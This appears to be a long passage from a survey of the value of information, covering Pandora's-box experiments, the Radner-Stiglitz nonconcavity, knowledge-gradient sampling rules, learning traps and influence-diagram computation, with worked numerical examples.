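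An experiment with larger differences between the options produced different results for the first move. In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris had 60 people play 100 rounds each. A risky box held 100 coins with probability 0.25, and a safe box held X coins with probability 0.5, where X varied from 41 to 99. Opening a box cost 20 coins. Half the participants could keep only a box they had opened. The other half had to open at least one box but could then take the other box unopened.

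When people had to open a box to keep it, the best plan was to start with the risky box if X was below 60. The one-step rule starts with it only if X is below 50, because the risky box has a one-step gain of 5 and the safe box a gain of X/2 − 20. Participants switched at an estimated 67, so they erred in the opposite direction from the one-step rule. They started with the risky box in 31 percent of rounds, compared with about 32 percent under the best plan and about 15 percent under the one-step rule. The close match with the best plan is partly luck, because about a quarter of first moves were still wrong, but the errors do not look like myopia.

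When people could take the second box unopened, starting with the risky box was always best, and they did so in 76 percent of rounds. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the one-step rule also leads to the risky box for every value of X. Participants in this group improved with practice and followed the entire optimal plan in 75 percent of rounds, compared with 58 percent in the other group.

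Both experiments used independent prizes. In Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov's *Space Exploration* (2026), similar options have similar payoffs, so inspecting one option also gives information about similar ones. Weitzman could not find a simple rule for this case, and the researchers only partly describe the best search. Their participants largely behaved as that partial solution predicts, and they adjusted their search to the strength and pattern of the correlations.

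## 1984 to 2021: Repeated noisy samples

Pandora learns exactly what a box holds when she opens it, but most observations reveal much less. One patient's response to a drug, or one day's sales at a new price, is mostly noise, and a decision maker may need dozens of such samples before the evidence could change her mind. The one-step rule can lead her to reject a series of samples that would be well worth taking.

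The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described a general form of this problem in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). They proved that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero, meaning that the value per unit falls to zero as the amount shrinks. Free information never has negative value, so if larger amounts are worth something, returns must increase over some range. This makes the value of information nonconcave, since a concave function never has increasing returns.

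### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Suppose the doctor can buy tests of different quality for the patient whose probability of disease is 0.3. A test with accuracy a gives the right result with probability a, whether or not he is diseased, so a test with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin flip. She will treat him unless a negative result lowers the probability of disease below 1/9, which requires an accuracy above 24/31, or about 77 percent. Above that accuracy, the test is worth 31a − 24.

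| Accuracy | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 7.0 |

Suppose a laboratory charges a fixed price for each percentage point of accuracy above 50. The doctor should buy a perfect test if the price is below 0.14 and nothing if it is above 0.14. She should never buy a moderately accurate test, and a tiny change in price can move her from one extreme to the other. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that the demand for information can jump in this way, and that people will tend to specialise in producing information.

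The doctor's test has no value below 77 percent accuracy because she has only two options. With a continuous choice, a weak signal changes the decision slightly, but the gain is very small. Suppose someone has to guess a number that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and loses the square of her error. Without information she should guess 0, for an expected loss of 1. A signal that is right 55 percent of the time moves her guess to 0.1 or −0.1 and lowers the expected loss by 0.01. A signal that is right 60 percent of the time lowers it by 0.04. Doubling the signal's advantage over a coin flip quadruples its value, so the value per unit of advantage is close to zero when the advantage is small.

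Chade and Schlee (2002) prove the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* by splitting the gain from a small amount of information into two parts. The first is what the decision maker would gain by varying her action with the result if the results carried no information. This cannot be positive, because her original action was already the best one without information. The second is the gain that arises because the results do carry some information. When the amount is small, her action is nearly the same after every result, so she gains only if the results become more probable in total. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so this gain per unit of information shrinks to zero as the amount does.

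### When the theorem applies

Radner and Stiglitz assumed that there were finitely many states and results, and that the probability of each result changed smoothly as the amount of information rose from zero. They also assumed that the best decision changed continuously from the decision made without information. Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and results, which most economic applications need. They also replaced the last assumption with separate conditions on the decision maker and the information. It is enough that she has a single best action for every belief, and that a small amount of information moves her beliefs only slightly, whatever the result.

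If either condition fails, the first small amount of information can be valuable. The doctor is indifferent between treating and waiting when the probability of disease is 1/9. A test that is right just 51 percent of the time is then worth 0.18, because either result makes one option better than the other. The other condition fails when information is rare but conclusive. At the doctor's original probability of 0.3, a test that reveals the truth with probability q, and otherwise reveals nothing, is worth 7q, so each percentage point of q, including the first, is worth 0.07.

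De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found that if information departs slowly enough from no information, the first small amount has zero marginal value to every decision maker, whatever her preferences.

In Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues' *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (2023), laboratory subjects guessed whether a jar of 100 balls was red or blue. Sixty of the balls matched the jar's colour. A correct guess paid 1,000 experimental dollars and a wrong one 300. Each subject saw four free draws and could buy up to five more, and the researchers varied whether the free draws came before or after the purchase.

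Suppose three of the four free draws are red. The probability that the jar is red is then 9/13. One or two more draws are worth nothing, because even two blue draws would only produce a tie and could not make blue the better guess. Three more draws are worth about 15 dollars together. Suppose instead that a subject has seen only two draws, both red, and knows that two more free draws are coming. Her probability that the jar is red is also 9/13, but a single purchased draw is worth the full 15 dollars, because it brings the number of draws still to come to three.

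The effect reverses for a subject who is undecided. If she has seen two red and two blue draws, one more is worth 70 dollars. If she has seen one of each and two free draws are still to come, a purchased draw is worth only 34 dollars. Free draws to come are therefore a complement to purchased draws when the evidence favours one colour and a substitute when it is balanced. Results from 156 students in Guatemala and California broadly matched these predictions. When the evidence so far favoured one colour, students bought more draws if they expected free ones later, and when it was balanced they bought fewer.

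### How to measure an amount of information

Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that marginal value "depends, of course, on the way the quantity of information is measured". A change of units makes no difference. Chade and Schlee show that if the first hour of research has no marginal value but a positive marginal cost, relabelling the hours cannot restore diminishing returns to the net value, because it changes the cost as well as the value.

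But the amount of information can be defined more flexibly. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures it by how far the results move the decision maker's beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Many different tests provide the same amount of information by this measure. If the decision maker can choose the one most useful for her decision, the value of information is concave in its amount, and the first bit has positive marginal value.

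Whitmeyer's proof works by mixing tests. A coin flip decides whether to run the best test that provides a small amount of information or the best test that provides a large amount. This mixture provides the average of the two amounts and has the average of the two values. The best test with that average amount is worth at least as much, so the value at the midpoint is at least the average of the values at the ends, as concavity requires.

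For the doctor, two options that provide the same number of bits can differ in value. A test with 77 percent accuracy provides about 0.19 of the 0.88 bits she lacks about whether her patient has the disease, and it is worth nothing to her. Running a perfect test with probability 0.21, and no test otherwise, provides the same number of bits on average and is worth 1.5.

Whitmeyer also considers the opposite extreme, in which the decision maker always gets the least useful test that provides a given amount of information. When the decision maker has finitely many options, the value is then almost never concave in the amount of information, because there is always a test that provides a small amount without changing her decision.

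In practice, someone collecting noisy samples cannot choose freely among all tests with a given number of bits. For example, a scientist whose instrument has a large error cannot exchange a hundred poor readings for a small chance of a perfect one.

Even for normally distributed signals, whether returns diminish from the start depends on how the signal improves with the amount of information, θ. For the scientist who was estimating an unknown mean, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, θ samples lower the variance by θ/(1 + θ), so returns diminish from the start. Now suppose a firm with the same variances learns about demand by changing its price. If a change of θ makes the effect of demand on sales θ times as large, while the noise stays the same, the firm's variance falls by θ²/(1 + θ²), so returns increase at first. At θ = 1, both have lowered the variance by 0.5. At θ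 = 0.1, the scientist has lowered it by 0.09 and the firm by 0.01.

Returns to information can also increase when it is measured by the number of samples. Chade and Schlee construct a decision with unlimited stakes in which each additional normally distributed sample is worth more than the one before. However, the economists Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that the marginal value of samples must eventually fall if there are finitely many actions and states.

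### The value of many samples of one alternative

Choosing the best of several alternatives is a common decision of this kind. For example, a researcher may have to pick one of several drug compounds after a limited number of experiments, each with random error. Statisticians call this problem ranking and selection.

Let σ be the standard deviation of her beliefs about one alternative, and let τ be the standard deviation of the error in one sample. She has n samples of that alternative to take. They will change her estimate of its value by a random amount, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation

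s = σ² / √(σ² + τ²/n)

If this alternative is not the current favourite, let the gap be the distance between its estimate and the favourite's. The samples matter only if they raise the estimate by more than the gap. If it is the favourite, the gap is its lead over the runner-up, and the samples matter only if they lower the estimate by more than that. In both cases the expected improvement is

value of n samples = s · f(−gap/s), with f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

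where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a draw below z.

Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, use the formula with n = 1 and call the result the knowledge gradient, a name Peter Frazier coined for the value of one sample in this setting. In their example, five alternatives have estimates of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. The estimates of the last three have standard deviations of 5, 3 and 4, and each sample has an error with standard deviation 1. Sampling the alternative with an estimate of 24 is worth 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the one with an estimate of 26. Its estimate is further below the highest, but its greater uncertainty more than makes up for this. Sampling the alternative with the highest estimate is worth the most, 0.75, because it may turn out to be worse than the runner-up.

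The one-step rule works well in this example because one sample removes most of the uncertainty about an alternative. The results are very different when samples are noisy. Suppose the value of one alternative is known, and the value of another is estimated to be 0.5 lower, with a standard deviation of 1. Each sample of the second alternative has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

| Samples | Value | Value per sample |
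|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000005 | 0.000000005 |
| 10 | 0.0061 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.0218 | 0.0011 |
| 40 | 0.0503 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.0998 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.1815 | 0.0002 |

One sample moves the estimate by about 0.1 on average, so the chance of a move of 0.5 or more in the right direction is about one in four million. A hundred samples move it by about 0.7, which often changes the decision. The marginal value of a sample rises until about the seventeenth and then falls, so the graph of value against sample size is S-shaped.

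At a price of 0.001 per sample, the researcher should buy about fifty, which cost 0.05 and are worth 0.062. Under the one-step rule she buys none. The rule is wrong at any price between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and about 0.00126. She would do even better to sample one at a time and stop early if the results were poor.

Radner and Stiglitz identified this problem, and their exception applies here too. If the two estimates were equal, the first sample would be worth 0.04, and each later sample would add less than the one before.

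### Ignoring identical alternatives

The S-shaped curve also affects how a researcher should divide a fixed number of free samples. According to *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010), when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to sample only some of them than to spread the samples evenly.

Suppose there are a hundred alternatives, and the researcher's beliefs about each one are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She has a hundred samples, each with an error of standard deviation 10, and must decide in advance how to divide them. The last column is the expected true value of the alternative she will choose.

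| Alternatives sampled | Samples of each | Expected value of her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 |

If she samples each alternative once, the highest of the hundred results will be high mainly because of a lucky error. If she samples five of them twenty times each, she chooses from a smaller group but can tell good alternatives from bad more reliably. It does not matter which five she picks, because she has no reason to think they are better than the other ninety-five.

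If she had only five alternatives, sampling them equally would give her 0.47, compared with 0.25 when she samples all hundred equally. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to the work of Powell's group, describes this as the possibility of having too many choices.

Frazier and Powell prove that the value of information is "eventually concave" in several classes of these problems, meaning that returns diminish once the researcher has sampled each alternative often enough. The one-step rule also finds the best alternative as the number of samples goes to infinity. But neither result helps a researcher whose budget runs out before returns start to diminish.

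### Valuing a run of samples

A one-step value can also be a poor guide to which alternative to sample first. Suppose a researcher has a known option worth 0 and two uncertain alternatives, each with an estimated value of −0.5. The first is the noisy one from before, with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 10. For the second, both standard deviations are 0.2. One sample of the second is worth about 1,500 times as much as one sample of the first. But a hundred samples of the first are worth about 260 times as much as a hundred of the second, because the second is very unlikely to be better than the known option, however well she measures it.

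Frazier and Powell's fix, which they call KG(*), scores each alternative by the value of a run of samples. For every n her budget allows, the researcher divides the value of taking n samples by n, and the alternative's score is the highest of these averages. She samples the alternative with the highest score, then recalculates. Here the first alternative scores 0.00126, from a run of about forty samples, and the second scores about 0.000035, from a run of four, so she starts with the first. If a single sample gives the highest average for every alternative, KG(*) and the one-step rule choose the same alternative.

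*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* proposed a similar method, the blinkered rule, in 2009. Each sample has a cost, and the researcher values sampling an alternative as if all her further samples would go to it. She finds the number of samples with the highest net value, and stops only if no number of samples of any one alternative is worth its cost. In the paper's simulations with normally distributed values, this rule did much better than the one-step rule. Researchers studying how a program should choose its computations later used the blinkered rule to decide which simulations to run before acting.

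Both methods take little computation, because the formula above gives the value of any number of samples directly. But they consider only one alternative at a time, so they can miss the value of sampling two together. Suppose alternative A is equally likely to be worth 8 or 12, and B is equally likely to be worth 5 or 9. Without more information, the researcher should choose A, which averages 10 to B's 7. Learning only A's value cannot change her choice, because even 8 is better than 7, and neither can learning only B's value, because 9 is less than 10. But if she learns both, she will switch to B when A is worth 8 and B is worth 9, so learning both is worth 0.25. Neither method would detect this value, because sampling A alone or B alone is worth nothing, however many samples she takes.

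### Choosing among correlated sources

In these examples, each sample gives information about only one alternative. In many problems, though, one source of information helps to interpret another. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017) study such a case in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* and find that myopic choice often does no harm.

Their decision maker wants to learn one unknown number, which I will call the target here only as shorthand.

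For a voter, the target might be the difference in quality between two candidates. Other unknowns include the biases of news outlets. Each source reports a fixed weighted sum of the unknowns, plus fresh noise. The unknowns and the noise are all normally distributed. In each period she takes the same number of samples, from any mix of sources and at the same cost, and then acts. Her payoff depends only on her actions and the target, and she does not see it until the end.

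In this setting, the myopic strategy is to take the samples that will most reduce the target's variance in the current period. This is a natural goal with normal distributions because the variance after sampling does not depend on the results, so the decision maker can calculate it in advance. Normal distributions also ensure that, when only the target matters, a lower variance is at least as good for every possible decision.

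Liang and colleagues also assume that no source is redundant: there are as many sources as unknowns, and the decision maker needs all of them to pin down the target. They prove three results, which hold for every payoff function:

- If she takes enough samples in each period, the myopic strategy is optimal from the first period.
- If the sources are separable, which roughly means that sampling one does not change how the others compare, the myopic strategy is optimal from the first period however few samples she takes.
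- For almost every other set of sources, there is an optimal strategy that becomes myopic after finitely many periods.

In one separable case, one source reports the sum of the target and several independent biases, and each of the other sources reports one of the biases. The sources are complements, because a report on a bias has no value until the decision maker has sampled the biased source. But she should sample the biased source first anyway, and the myopic strategy does so.

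The myopic strategy can fail when the composition of the best set of samples changes as the set grows. One of the paper's examples has three independent unknowns, a target and two biases, each with variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. The first source measures the target minus the first bias, the second measures the first bias minus the second bias, and the third measures the second bias.

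| Samples of the three sources | Total | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.478 |
| 4, 1, 1 or 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 0.459 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.455 |

The best set of five samples uses the first source four times and the third not at all. The best set of six uses the first source only three times. Someone who has taken the best five samples cannot reach the best six by adding one more, so she has to choose between the lowest variance after five samples and the lowest after six. The wrong choice raises the variance only slightly here, from 0.455 to 0.459.

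Conflicts of this kind fade as evidence accumulates. At first, the decision maker's beliefs about what the different sources measure are correlated, so sampling one source can greatly change the value of sampling another. After many samples of every source, these beliefs are nearly independent, and sampling a source mainly lowers the value of sampling it again. The problem then looks almost separable. If samples come in large blocks, this happens within the first period.

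She needs a larger block if her initial beliefs are more correlated or more precise. More precise beliefs change less with each sample, so the correlations take longer to fade. Liang and colleagues give a formula for a block size that is always sufficient. For the three sources above it comes to 252 samples per period, though she may need far fewer.

These results are compatible with the failures of the one-step rule described earlier, because they concern which source to sample, not whether to sample. The number of samples per period is fixed, and the decision maker still has to plan ahead to decide when to stop. However, she can work out the best sequence of samples first and then solve the stopping problem as if that sequence were given. The theorem therefore doesn't help a researcher with one poor instrument decide whether the first of a hundred readings is worth taking.

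The theorem also requires a single target. It covers a choice between two alternatives because only the difference between them matters. With three or more, there are several differences to learn, and the samples that are best for learning one may not be best for another. Liang and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper that their argument does not extend to that case, so the theorem does not apply to the researcher with a known option and two uncertain ones.

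### Learning traps

The assumption that no source is redundant is also essential. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2020) drops it and considers a series of researchers who study the same question. Each researcher takes the one sample that will teach her most about the target right now, then publishes the result. In the paper's motivating example, researchers study whether dopamine levels predict Parkinson's disease and have to choose among imperfect ways of measuring dopamine.

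In the simplest case, there are three sources. The errors have variance 1, and the bias is independent of the target.

| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| Sensitive but biased instrument | 3 × target + bias |
| Calibration study | bias |
| Plain instrument | target |

Precision is 1 divided by variance, and independent evidence about the target adds to it. The calibration study adds nothing by itself. A sample from the plain instrument always adds 1. A first sample from the biased instrument adds 9/(v + 1), where v is the variance of the bias. If v is above 8, this is less than 1, so the first researcher uses the plain instrument. She learns nothing about the bias, so every later researcher faces the same comparison and makes the same choice.

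The other two sources would be much better together. Subtracting a calibration reading from a biased reading leaves three times the target plus noise of variance 2, which adds 4.5 to the precision. Two samples from the plain instrument add only 2. After a hundred samples, researchers who split them equally between the biased instrument and the calibration study have gained about 225 in precision, compared with 100 for those who use only the plain instrument. Liang and Mu call the outcome for researchers who use only the plain instrument a learning trap.

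A single calibration study would end the trap. It would lower the variance of the bias below 1, so the next researcher would gain at least 4.5 from the biased instrument and would switch to it. No researcher runs the study because only later researchers would benefit. If each researcher could take two samples, the first would choose one calibration reading and one biased reading, and the trap would never form.

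Whether traps are possible depends on how many sources it takes to learn the target. Liang and Mu define a complementary set as a group of sources that would reveal the target if researchers sampled them forever, but would not if any one were missing. Suppose there are K unknowns, including the target and all the biases. If every complementary set has K sources, researchers cannot learn the target without also learning all the biases, so they eventually discover the best sources, whatever they believed at the start. If some complementary set is smaller, they may learn the target slowly without ever learning the biases that keep them from using better sources. Here K is 2, and the plain instrument forms a complementary set by itself.

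Their contrasting example has two biases and four sources, any three of which are enough to reveal the target. One source reports ten times the target plus a mixture of both biases, so the best set includes it. Researchers who start with the other three also learn both biases, which makes the fourth source more attractive until they switch to it.

A trap can make learning slower than the best rate by an arbitrarily large factor. If the target never changes, researchers in a trap still learn it eventually, so for a patient society the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. The average loss can remain large if the target drifts over time, because the researchers never catch up.

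Liang and Mu suggest two remedies. A funding agency can pay for studies of the biases, which have no immediate value to the researchers who run them. It can also reward researchers for what they learn over several studies, so that they have a reason to use the first study to calibrate. Liang and Mu say that public funding for basic and methodological research, and tenure decisions based on a body of work, already serve these purposes.

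## 1994 to 2022: Computing the value of one observation in influence diagrams

In the examples so far, valuing an observation takes a few lines of arithmetic. A realistic model of a patient or an oil field can have hundreds of interdependent variables. Even the myopic value of a single test takes a lot of computation in such a model, because the result changes the probability of everything connected to it. In the 1990s, researchers looked for ways to value every available observation without repeating the whole computation for each one. They used influence diagrams, which Howard and his colleagues had developed in the 1970s.

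An influence diagram represents chance variables as ovals, decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. An arrow into an oval or a diamond means that the variable's probabilities or the utility depend on the item where the arrow starts. An arrow into a rectangle means that the decision maker knows the state of that item when she decides.

Cooper (2013) gives a small example in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a 1988 workshop paper. In medical terms, a disease sets off a process in the body that produces a finding a doctor can look for. The patient has the disease with probability 0.4. The process is active in 80 percent of diseased patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. The finding appears in 70 percent of patients whose process is active and 20 percent of the rest. The doctor chooses between two treatments.

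| | If diseased | If healthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Treatment 2 | −3 | 7 | 3 |

An arrow from the finding to the treatment decision means that the decision maker looks for the finding before choosing a treatment. If it is present, the probability of disease rises to 0.62 and she should choose Treatment 1, which is then worth 2.1. If it is absent, she should choose Treatment 2, which is then worth 4.4. On average she gets 3.48. Without the arrow she chooses Treatment 2 and gets 3 on average, so the finding has a myopic value of 0.48.

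The value of an observation is therefore the difference between the solutions of two diagrams that differ by one arrow. Zhang, Qi and Poole (2013) define it this way in *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams*, which dates from 1993. They save time by reusing parts of the first solution to find the second.

### Counting the network calculations

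Dittmer and Jensen let the decision maker ask about at most one variable at a time, and they measure computational work in propagations. A propagation enters a fact, such as a test result, into the network and updates the probabilities of all the other variables. They assume the network is so large that each propagation is slow but feasible.

The simplest case has one decision, which does not affect any chance variable. The utility depends on the decision and on a hypothesis H, such as which disease the patient has. To value a test, the doctor needs the probability of each disease after each result. She can enter every result of every test in turn, which takes 40 propagations for 20 tests with two results each. Or she can enter each disease, read off the probability of every test result given that disease, and use Bayes' rule to reverse the probabilities. If there are two diseases, this takes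 two propagations for all 20 tests. She can use whichever method takes fewer propagations, so the number needed is the smaller of the number of states of H and the total number of test results.

This shortcut is less useful when the utility depends on many variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, H has 1,024 states. The decision may also affect some of these variables, as a treatment affects recovery. For these cases, Dittmer and Jensen adapt a method from Cooper's paper that turns the utility into a chance variable.

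Cooper rescales the utilities to run from 0 to 1. In his example, he adds 3 to each utility and divides by 10, so Treatment 1 scores 0.7 for a diseased patient and 0.2 for a healthy one, and Treatment 2 scores 0 and 1. He then replaces the utility with a variable that is "yes" with a probability equal to the score. A treatment's expected score is now the probability of "yes", which any program for updating probabilities can calculate. When the finding is present, the probability of "yes" under Treatment 1 is 0.51, so its expected utility is 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1.

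Dittmer and Jensen use this variable to value all the tests together. Let S(d|e) be the expected score of option d, given what the decision maker knows. By Bayes' rule, its score after a test result a is

S(d|e, a) = S(d|e) · P(a|yes, d, e) / P(a|d, e)

To get the two probabilities on the right, she enters option d twice, once with "yes" and once without. Each propagation gives the probability of every result of every test in the network. With k options, she therefore needs at most 2k propagations, regardless of how many tests there are or how many variables affect the utility. In most problems the decision does not affect the test results, so P(a|d, e) is the same for every option and k propagations are enough. With two treatments and 20 tests, she needs two propagations.

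Two propagations also give the value of observing each variable in Cooper's example.

| | Disease | Process | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is present | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| The same, given Treatment 1 and "yes" | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.495 |
| The same, given Treatment 2 and "yes" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Myopic value | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.48 |

Before any observation, Treatment 1 scores 0.4 and Treatment 2 scores 0.6. A present finding contributes 0.4 × 0.495 = 0.198 to Treatment 1's score and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to Treatment 2's. An absent finding contributes 0.202 and 0.45, respectively. Taking the better treatment in each case gives 0.198 + 0.45 = 0.648, which is 0.048 more than 0.6. Multiplying by 10 to undo the rescaling gives 0.48, as before.

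### Observations that depend on the decision

Before using any of these methods, the analyst has to check that the observation could come before the decision. Miller's group found in the 1970s that a quantity affected by the decision needs more than one random variable. *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa 2013), a 1994 conference paper, gives an example in which a space agency can send a landing craft to Mars or Venus. Either mission succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, and failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Without more information, the agency should choose Venus, for an expected value of 56.

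The value of knowing whether a mission will succeed may depend on its destination. In Ezawa's example, the outcomes on the two planets match about 91 percent of the time.

| What the agency learns | Expected value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | – |
| Whether "the mission" will succeed, as if both outcomes were the same | 64 | 8 |
| Whether a Mars landing would succeed | 58.94 | 2.94 |
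| Whether a Venus landing would succeed | 65.84 | 9.84 |
| Both | 65.84 | 9.84 |

Asking about Venus alone is as good as asking about both, because the agency should go to Venus if that landing would succeed and to Mars if it would fail. A model with only one variable for the outcome would not show this. Howard later called a diagram canonical if no decision affects any of its chance variables, and Poh and Horvitz explain that analysts can put any decision problem into this form by adding variables like the two outcomes here.

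### Several decisions

An observation can also affect a series of decisions. In the diagram that Zhang and colleagues use, an oil company decides whether to test a site, whether to drill, and how to sell the oil. It will learn the state of the market before it sells, but an expert could predict the market before it drills. The question is how much more the information is worth if the company gets it before drilling.

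Suppose drilling costs 70 and is certain to find oil, and the market is equally likely to be high or low. The company can sell the oil at the market price, which brings in 100 if the market is high and 20 if it is low, or under a fixed contract for 65.

| When the company learns the state of the market | Best plan | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Do not drill | 0 |
| After drilling, before selling | Drill, then use the contract only if the market is low | 12.5 |
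| Before drilling | Drill only if the market is high | 15 |

For problems with several decisions, Dittmer and Jensen define the value of information as the gain from observing a variable just before decision i instead of just before a later decision j. They set j to infinity if the decision maker would otherwise never observe the variable. For example, learning about the market before drilling is worth 15 compared with never learning about it, but only 2.5 compared with learning about it before selling.

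Solving the last decision first and replacing it with a fixed table of utilities can undervalue an observation, because the observation may change that decision. If the company will never learn about the market, its best sales plan is the contract, which brings in 65 compared with an average of 60 at the market price. A table based on the contract shows drilling losing 5 whether the market is high or low, so a market report before drilling appears worthless. The report is really worth 15, because a company that knows the market is high will drill and sell at the market price. The fixed table would be accurate only if the observation had no bearing on the later decisions, which Dittmer and Jensen say is rarely true.

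### One tree for two diagrams

Their solution builds on a method they had published with Frank Jensen in 1994. That method groups the variables into overlapping clusters, which form a junction tree. Each cluster has a table with an entry for every combination of its variables' states. A program solves the problem by removing variables as it moves through the tree towards one end, the root. It removes a chance variable by summing over its states, and a decision by keeping the best option.

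The program has to remove the variables in reverse order of time, so it removes a variable later if that variable is observed earlier. The order matters because adding and then choosing gives a different result from choosing and then adding. In the doctor's first example, adding first gives 87, the expected utility without the test, and choosing first gives 90.2, the expected utility with it.

In Dittmer and Jensen's example, the decision maker makes three decisions, D1, D2 and D3. She observes C after D1, observes A and E after D2, and never observes B. The junction tree has four clusters: {D1, C}, {C, D2, E}, {A, E, D3} and {A, E, B}. To find the value of observing B before D1, Dittmer and Jensen add B to the first three clusters. They can then remove B at the start, as if she never observes it, or at the end, as if she observes it before D1. The difference between the two results is the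 value of the observation. The same tree also gives the value of observing B just before D2 or D3.

If every variable has two states, adding B increases the number of table entries from 28 to 48. If B has ten states and the others have two, the number rises from 60 to 240. In the worst case, adding a variable multiplies the size of the tree by almost the number of states that variable has. Dittmer and Jensen admit that this is no better than solving the original tree once for each state, and that the tables may become too large for a computer if there are many variables to value.

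Shachter's *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013, first appeared in 1999) describes a program that avoids the larger tables. It keeps the original tree and sets B to each of its states in turn. It recalculates only the clusters between B and the root, and adds up the results just after finding the best option for the decision in question. This takes the same arithmetic as the enlarged tree but much less memory. The program still handles only one variable at a time, and Shachter left the extension to any set of observations for future research.

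Instead of using a single tree, Ezawa builds and solves a separate diagram for each possible order of observations and decisions. Dittmer and Jensen object that constructing junction trees is hard work, so it is better to build as few as possible. Another option is to add the decision whether to observe B to the diagram. The diagram then needs a second version of B, which has the same state as B if the decision maker observes it and the state "no observation" otherwise. Dittmer and Jensen find this approach unintuitive, and its junction tree is larger than their own enlarged tree.

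### Looking ahead over decisions but not over observations

Dittmer and Jensen's calculation is less myopic than the formula for a single decision. The value of observing B before D1 includes the better choices that this observation allows at D2 and D3. It also takes into account the observations already planned, C, A and E. But it leaves out the option of observing another variable in response to the result of B.

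Suppose that the doctor's diagram in the earlier example includes both the scan and the blood type, but she is not due to observe either. Adding an arrow to the treatment decision from just one of them does not change her expected utility. The method therefore gives each a value of zero, although together they are worth 7. If she were already due to learn the blood type, the method would correctly value the scan at 7.

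An explicit decision about whether to observe doesn't have this limitation. If the diagram has such a decision for every test at every stage, solving it gives the best conditional plan, but the diagram then has as many states of knowledge as the full recursion. Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira (2023) use this kind of model in *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation*. In one of their examples, a car owner can have the engine inspected, which does not change the chance of a breakdown but helps him decide on maintenance. They convert the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas and some whole-number variables, which standard software can solve. They apply this method to planning climate research, technology research and emissions from 2030 to 2070. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear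 programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), most of the best recent methods for solving influence diagrams use this kind of conversion.

### Telling from the arrows that an observation is worthless

Some observations are worthless whatever the probabilities and utilities are, and the decision maker can identify them without arithmetic. Poh and Horvitz prove that a variable has no value if it gives no information about the utility once she has chosen an option. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates this with a coin flip. If a player wins 1 for calling the coin correctly, seeing it first is worth 0.5. If the prize depends only on her call, the diagram has no arrow from the coin to the prize, and seeing the coin is worthless whatever the prizes are.

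In larger diagrams, analysts use a rule called d-separation to work out which variables can give information about which others. Information can pass along a path of arrows unless the decision maker knows a variable in the middle. However, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head blocks the path until she knows its state or the state of something it affects.

The scan is such a variable because its result depends on both the disease and the blood type. The path from the blood type to the disease is blocked until the doctor sees the scan, so learning the blood type first is worthless whatever the numbers are. The path from the scan to the disease is open, and the scan is worthless by itself only because the two blood types are equally common, which the arrows do not show. If 90 percent of patients had the first blood type, the scan would be right 90 percent of the time and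 would be worth 3.9.

This also means that the doctor should not delete the blood type from her model just because it has no value now. Poh and Horvitz extend their theorem to sets of variables, which avoids this mistake because the scan and the blood type together have an open path to the disease.

Their ordering result, that a variable is worth no more than one that separates it from the utility, can also save work. In Cooper's example, the doctor can tell from the arrows that the disease is worth at least as much as the process, and the process at least as much as the finding. The calculated values, 2.80, 1.76 and 0.48, follow this order. Poh and Horvitz give an example with seven chance variables, where the arrows show that four are each worth no more than some other variable. If all the observations cost the same, an analyst looking for the best one has to calculate only three values.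 In a doctoral thesis, *Value of Information in Decision Systems*, Xu (2003) developed an efficient algorithm for finding these orderings.

### A complete test for several decisions

When there are several decisions, an observation may matter for one but not another. Shachter's algorithm starts with the last decision and finds which of the available observations could matter for it. It then treats that decision as a chance variable that depends only on those observations, and moves to the previous decision. In Dittmer and Jensen's example, the decision maker knows C, A, E and her first two choices when she reaches D3, but only A matters for D3, and only C matters for D2.

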